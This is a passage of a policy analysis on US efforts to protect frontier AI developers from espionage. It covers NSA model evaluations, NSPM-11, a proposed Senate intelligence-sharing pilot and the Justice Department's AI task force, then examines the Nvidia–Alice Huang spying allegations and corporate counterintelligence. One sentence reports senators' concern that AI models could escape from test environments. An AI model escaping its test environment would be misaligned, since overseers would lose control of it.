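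Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the evaluation, and that the NSA may not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer might worry that a flaw found in a friendly security exercise would reach the officials who evaluate its models. No one has publicly shown that this has happened, but section 4(c) sets no limits on how agencies may use what a partner tells them.

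Anthropic has more reason than most AI companies to be careful. The Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the department's action. Defense One reported in late August that the dispute was ongoing.

In NSPM-11, Trump made it policy that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. He told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can exempt a company for up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security, but must report the exemption to two White House advisers within 30 days. One permitted reason is "threat intelligence sharing".

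This exception suggests that the White House expected agencies to need some companies' knowledge of foreign hackers even after falling out with them. Anthropic is an obvious example, since much of what the government published about distillation in September had already appeared in the company's report. But a waiver that lasts a year at most is a weak basis for work that depends on trust. It is also unclear when agencies would need one, because they can warn a company for free, with no contract that would have to be ended.

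Cooperation seems to have survived the dispute. The NSA obtained exemptions that let it experiment with Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a New York Times report that Defense One cited. It was using the model to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency then lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate argument over export controls, until the administration lifted the restrictions. These arrangements covered the NSA's use of Anthropic's products, so they don't show whether Anthropic was willing to tell the agency about the company's own security problems.

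### The Senate's plan for a three-year pilot

Congress has considered more detailed rules. Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot program at the AI Security Center to share intelligence with AI companies.

| Subject | Terms in section 701 |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | US citizens that develop, deploy or operate AI models or critical infrastructure for them, and do so for an intelligence agency or the Defense Department |
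| Timing | The NSA must start within 180 days of the bill becoming law and run the pilot for three years |
| Selection | The NSA may consider a company's importance to national security, its ability to keep secrets, and whether it has cleared staff or is willing to add some |
| Fairness | The NSA may not favour one competitor over another or exclude a company for its political views |
| Company's duties | Use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity, and get permission before passing it to anyone outside the eligible companies and the intelligence agencies |
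| Protection for what companies share | Exemption from public-records laws, with no loss of trade-secret protection or legal privilege |
| Reporting | The NSA must assess the results for Congress at least 90 days before the pilot ends |

The pilot's eligibility rule is narrower than NSPM-11's, which lets any willing company with advanced technology take part. A frontier developer with no defence or intelligence customers could not join the pilot, however valuable its weights were. If agencies ended all their contracts with Anthropic, it could lose its place, despite the rule against excluding companies for their views. Each participant must also be "a United States citizen", an odd requirement for a program aimed at companies, and the NSA would have to work out how to apply it.

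The bill would require the NSA to write procedures for turning secret reports into something companies can use, though it would not give anyone a clearance. One technique it lists is the tear line. An analyst writes the full report at the top of a page and a less sensitive summary below a line, and the reader can pass on only the summary. In the consultancy's case, the top might contain the intercepted message, and the bottom the consultancy's name and a warning to search for its emails. The NSA would still choose what to share, because the bill does not require it to warn a company about any particular threat.

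Senators defined threat information broadly to include sabotage of training data, tampering with software that AI systems rely on, and covert attempts to extract a model's abilities in order to improve a foreign one. The last of these is distillation, so companies in the pilot could discuss it without first deciding whether it was theft or a breach of contract.

The rule on sharing the intelligence with others could cause difficulties. Suppose the NSA told OpenAI that a certain reseller was supplying accounts to a Chinese developer. OpenAI could close the accounts and discuss the matter with another eligible company. But it would need the NSA's permission to warn the reseller, or to warn a startup that had no government customers but was probably a target of the same people. Section 701 also provides no antitrust exemption or protection from lawsuits, so companies would still depend on the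 2015 act for both.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. It will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if Trump signed it in late December, the NSA would have until about June 2027 to start the pilot.

The House Intelligence Committee said its version would write the AI Security Center into law, expand the center's role, and strengthen requirements for sharing information about AI threats and safety. A later NSA director could not then simply close the center.

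### The July hearing and the comparison with quantum research

Witnesses at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026 wanted the agencies to do more. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies, and that the United States had to "rethink counterintelligence" because the government no longer held all the important secrets. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, expected AI to help catch spies by doing analysis that people cannot do. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that many US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

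DiMolfetta quoted only former officials in his report on the hearing. Their agreement suggests that experienced outsiders saw a gap, but they could not say publicly what the agencies were doing in secret. Section 4(c) was also less than seven weeks old at the time, so the witnesses could hardly judge its results.

DiMolfetta compares the AI order with Trump's orders on quantum computing, a technology that could eventually break much of today's encryption. The quantum orders gave the FBI a protective role, but section 4(c) of the AI order leaves the bureau out and depends on companies being willing to take part.

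The difference may have a practical reason. Much quantum research takes place in national laboratories and universities that depend on federal grants, so the government already has a say in their security. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. That would explain why Trump asked for their consent, but not why he gave the FBI no assignment. The bureau can watch for foreign spies around a company without the company's permission.

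### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. Its purpose includes protecting important AI technologies and prosecuting people who use them unlawfully, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the group coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House task force.

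The task force could help AI companies by pursuing people who steal from them, as the disbanded strike force did. But its first guidance, which the Department of Justice (2026) announced on December 3, concerns the companies' own conduct. It is for prosecutors judging the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. Prosecutors generally consider these programs when deciding whether to charge a company, so the guidance gives companies a reason to improve them but does not require any measure. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, urged companies to limit what AI agents can do, monitor them and "welcome independent testing".

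A developer that discovers a theft therefore has to report it to a department that may also be examining its business practices. An honest company usually has little to fear from that, but its lawyers will probably want to review the facts before anyone calls the FBI, and a suspect could leave the country in the meantime.

### Whether security should be compulsory

Trump specified that his June 2 order could not be used to create a mandatory licensing system for AI models. He may have lacked the legal authority to create one. Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review was "the legal ceiling" without a new law. He was talking about making companies submit their models, but a general security standard for private developers would probably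 need Congress too. The president can demand more from companies that sell to the government. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that the policies in NSPM-11 would probably become contract requirements.

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that rules would slow American companies. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Voluntary cooperation also helps counterintelligence, because an employer that trusts the agencies may mention a faint suspicion, such as an odd question at a conference, that no reporting rule would cover.

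The best argument for compulsory standards is that a company does not bear the whole cost of a theft. Suppose stolen weights would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales and do $5 billion of damage to the country, and that a $100 million security program would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The program is worth $500 million to the country but only $50 million to the developer, so the developer would sensibly decline to buy it. A voluntary partnership helps only if the government makes the program much cheaper or persuades the developer to spend more than the program is worth to it.

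Rules would not guarantee good security either. Cleared contractors must meet detailed requirements, yet inspectors documented more than 800 violations in a year. A standard written for today's data centers could soon be out of date, and a small developer might spend its limited security budget on paperwork. The European Union has tried to avoid these problems by requiring providers of the most capable models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity, without listing every measure. This leaves more room for judgment and disagreement about what is adequate.

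A 2025 California law takes a lighter approach, requiring large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. States may find it harder to go further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the task force is absorbing the unit that sues states over their AI laws.

In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate AI safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. They were mainly concerned about what the models could do, including escaping from test environments. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill on testing models before release. This bill is more relevant to espionage because it includes model theft among the vulnerabilities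 of an AI system.

Voluntary partnerships are probably enough for agencies to share intelligence with developers, who want it and lose little by accepting it. They are less likely to get developers to report their own breaches. OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI about the 2023 breach because they judged that it did not threaten national security, and they could do the same under section 4(c). A law requiring frontier developers to report serious intrusions in confidence would cost far less than a full security standard, and it would let the FBI and NSA check a developer's judgment of the threat against what they knew about other attacks.

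## The Nvidia affair

US intelligence officials reportedly concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, was passing information to China. Huang says nobody in the government warned him. A duty to report intrusions would help the FBI and NSA learn what AI companies already know, but in this case the government reportedly had information that the company lacked.

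### What a spy could learn from Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. Google relies largely on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI use large numbers of Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia therefore knows things about the industry that no single developer does. Suppose one developer orders 300,000 chips for the spring and a rival orders 100,000 for the autumn. Someone who saw both orders could estimate when each company would start training its next large model, and how large that model might be. Without a source at Nvidia, a foreign intelligence service would need one inside each developer to learn the same things.

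A chief executive knows which products are coming and which customers will get scarce chips first, though he may not have detailed chip designs. Huang also had unusual access to President Trump and had successfully lobbied the administration to loosen limits on chip sales to China, according to *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), a summary of the first New York Times report. Someone he confided in could have told Beijing which restrictions American officials were considering and where they might compromise.

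### What is known, alleged and denied

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and no relation to Jensen Huang. She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. A Megaspeed affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to the New York Times, as cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would pay for about 96,000 chips.

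At the end of October 2026, the Times reported that American officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Surveillance of her had revealed her close relationship with Huang. Officials were also examining whether she had steered advanced chips to China. The two suspicions are separate, since a company can break export rules without employing a spy.

No one has publicly proved either suspicion. On November 5, three House chairmen described her as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, according to IANS. Their description relies on press reports, so it adds no independent evidence. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Huang told House leaders in a written statement that he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised its secrets or national security, according to *What Is Megaspeed?*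 (2026).

Alice Huang does not appear to have answered the allegation publicly. She was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials, according to one source in The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026). This is weak evidence for or against the allegation, because she is a Chinese citizen and the story had made her famous.

Huang's own account changed. On October 29 he said that their interactions had concerned Megaspeed and were "completely normal and not unusual", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). On November 8 he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. In December he told senators that he and Alice Huang had had an affair from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He said he never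 had any indication that she might be linked to Chinese intelligence.

His first answer does not show that he gave away secrets, since people often hide affairs for private reasons. But a foreign intelligence service can use a hidden affair for blackmail, so counterintelligence officers would have wanted to know about it.

### Resignation and return

Nvidia stood by Huang at first, and its board announced an independent investigation on November 8. He resigned around November 12, after reports of other affairs, but was back by November 23. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2026) says the board restored him at Trump's behest.

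Trump said the government had "no reason to believe" that Huang's return endangered national security, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche gave assurances that Huang was not under investigation, Gooding (2026) reported in *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress*. Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

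These assurances are limited. The government could have been investigating Alice Huang or Megaspeed without investigating him. The board announced its own inquiry only about two weeks before he returned, which left little time to examine years of messages and several devices.

### Who knew, and when

No agency appears to have said when it first suspected Alice Huang. The best clue is when officials reportedly briefed the president about her. In *The Nvidia Honeypot*, Figliuzzi (2026) put that briefing about a year before November 2026. Figliuzzi once led counterintelligence at the FBI, but he relied on press reports. According to Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026), people with knowledge of US intelligence told the Times that officials had warned Trump at least twice. Trump says no one ever flagged her as a possible spy.

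| Date | Who knew | What they knew | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Jensen Huang | He had begun an affair with a Megaspeed executive | His testimony |
| 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel | Nvidia had stopped selling chips to Megaspeed | His testimony |
| About November 2025 | President Trump | Officials suspected Alice Huang of working for China | Unnamed sources; Trump denies it |
| October 2026 | The public | Officials suspected Alice Huang | The New York Times |

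If the unnamed sources are right, officials suspected her by late 2025, when the alleged affair was either ending or had a few months left. A warning then would have come too late to prevent most of it, but Huang could still have replaced the phone and laptop she could allegedly have used, and told Nvidia what she might have seen.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he told Huang "right away" about the 2025 block on sales to Megaspeed, and that Huang accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang had testified the day before that he learned of the block "quite a bit later". If Teter is right, Huang knew about it in 2025, possibly while he was still seeing a Megaspeed executive.

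Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, believed Teter had not known about the affair, according to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026). So Nvidia's chief lawyer knew there was a problem with the customer, and intelligence officials reportedly knew about the relationship. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to question Huang.

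Paoletto also reported that, according to a congressman, Teter said Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia. The job could have given her access to the company's plans for lobbying on export controls, but it is also an ordinary one for someone with her contacts to want.

### Whether anyone warned Nvidia

Huang has consistently said that the government did not warn him. Raw Story's *Trump hung out to dry by embattled tech CEO* (2026) reports that he said so in October and again in his opening statement to House leaders, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. In sworn testimony on December 1, he said no one had given him a defensive briefing, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to the committee's summary, he also said he knew nothing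 of China's Ministry of State Security, the agency Alice Huang allegedly worked for.

The two chairmen who chose the excerpts in that summary accused him of "willful blindness". But if his ignorance is genuine, that is a reason to brief him. Even a general talk about how Chinese intelligence approaches executives would have told him something new.

An agency that doubted Huang might have gone to a director or to Nvidia's security staff without his knowledge, so his testimony does not settle whether any agency did. If Teter was unaware of the affair, it is less likely that an agency fully warned the company's lawyers.

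Huang also held a security clearance, though he told the committee he had no idea what type. People with clearances generally have to report close personal ties to foreign citizens. House lawmakers asked whether he had violated the terms of his clearance, and said that he repeatedly could not recall key details. The clearance makes the government's reported silence harder to explain. Agencies often struggle to warn executives who are not allowed to hear classified information, but that may not have been an obstacle here.

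### What investigators could lose by warning him

Officials had a serious reason to hesitate, because the person they would have had to warn was in a relationship with Alice Huang, whom they were reportedly watching. If he had asked her about the warning or stopped answering her messages, she could have realized that she was under suspicion. Investigators might then have lost the chance to identify her contacts in Chinese intelligence or find out where Megaspeed's chips had gone.

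Investigators also had to consider whether Huang was a victim or was knowingly helping her. No public evidence suggests that he knowingly helped her, but investigators who had not yet ruled it out would have been reluctant to tell him what they knew.

An earlier case shows that a warning can end a suspected agent's access to a target but may also disrupt an investigation. Axios reported in 2020 that around 2015 the FBI had warned Congressman Eric Swalwell about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese agent who had helped raise money for his campaign. Swalwell cut off contact with her. Fang left the United States unexpectedly in mid-2015, while the investigation was under way. Investigators did not accuse Swalwell of wrongdoing.

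Officials could have given Huang a limited warning. The Times had reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed. An FBI agent could have cited that report and advised Huang to be careful with everyone connected to the company, without revealing the surveillance or naming anyone. Huang might have ignored such vague advice, but giving it would have risked little.

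The case for waiting also weakens with time. Investigators may learn a lot in the first months of surveillance and much less after a year, while the target keeps talking. If they were waiting to arrest Alice Huang, they waited too long, since she is now reportedly in Beijing.

### Claims that politics interfered

Other explanations have little to do with protecting an investigation. The first Times report described Trump as wary of complicating trade with China and of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which were helping the economy and the stock market. CNN's Jamie Gangel reported that Huang's closeness to Trump may have affected how the FBI handled the matter, according to Raw Story's *'Where was the FBI?'* (2026).

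Curlee (2026), a commentator, went further, concluding that someone had ordered investigators not to look. She pointed out that when a foreign intelligence service targets someone, the FBI normally questions that person, investigators secure their devices, and the intelligence community assesses the damage. According to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026), Huang testified that he had returned his old devices to Nvidia, and told a senator who wanted a forensic examination that he would "love to cooperate".

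This suggests but does not prove that someone gave such an order. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether federal officials had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." Before October 2026, investigators might have avoided him to keep their work secret. That reason no longer applied once the Times published its story. If the FBI had still not asked Nvidia for the devices by December, the FBI would need a different explanation.

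### The rule on remote access to chips

The affair also drew attention to a gap in export controls, which mainly govern where chips go. A Chinese developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

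Huang had defended Megaspeed in October by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. A count can show that the chips are still in the building, but not who is using them.

On November 19, the government published a measure called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Deeks and Eichensehr wrote that the allegations about Huang had made tighter controls possible. The government also blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, which now need a special license to do business in the United States.

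Controls on remote access depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a shell company, much as distillers hide behind resellers. The controls could make it harder for China to use Nvidia's chips, but they would not help an executive find out that a friend might be a spy, which is the problem that Huang's case raised.

### Demands for more inquiries

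Huang conceded at the December 3 Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, though he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, and Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of its board members. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear on December 17. The House chairmen released Teter's transcript on December 7 and then called for further investigation.

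Most of these demands concern what Nvidia and the Commerce Department did about chips. Goldman (2026), in *I’m a counterintelligence expert, and I’m wondering why the FBI and CIA*, asked why Congress was not investigating the agencies' failure to intervene. Warren asked why "our government let him do that", but she was talking about Huang's business with China. The congressional intelligence committees are better placed to examine whether the agencies gave a warning, because they can ask in secret when any briefings took place and why any were withheld.

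### Proposals for corporate counterintelligence

Several writers responded by calling on companies to protect their leaders better. *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) proposed counterintelligence training for chief executives. *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* (Gonawela, 2026) argued that companies at the center of US-China competition should treat an executive's sudden departure as a national security issue and plan for it. Deeks and Eichensehr want Congress to find out whether other important companies are equally unaware of espionage, and to push the companies and the government to improve their defences.

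Some AI companies had already begun hiring for counterintelligence. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). But such a team would struggle to investigate the company's chief executive, because a security chief who reports to him has an obvious reason not to ask about his private life. It would help if the security chief reported to an independent director instead.

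Companies also need something in return from the government. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators said they were helping companies guard against spies, but some executives described the help as often one-sided. A company that reports its suspicions and hears nothing back will have less reason to report again.

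Privacy is a strong objection to making these duties compulsory. An executive's relationships are mostly none of an employer's business, and California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government. A narrower rule could require senior staff to disclose close relationships with employees of customers, suppliers and competitors. Many companies already ask about such conflicts of interest. The narrower rule would have covered Alice Huang without requiring anyone to ask about her nationality.

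A duty to warn boards could also give officials power over who runs a company. Suppose an agency tells Nvidia's directors that it suspects a friend of their chief executive of spying but cannot show them the evidence. The directors would have to either ignore a possible spy or remove the chief executive over a claim that neither they nor he could test. Officials could reduce this danger by recommending precautions, such as new devices and limits on what he shares, and leaving decisions about his job to the board.

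Political influence may be the hardest problem to solve. Under a deal Huang negotiated with Trump, the government takes 25 percent of Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China, so it gains when Nvidia sells more of them. A president could suppress a warning to protect an ally, or use one to damage an executive who had opposed him. Congress could require career officials to record each decision about whether to warn and send the records to the intelligence committees. A president could still order the officials not to issue a warning, but members of both parties could find out.
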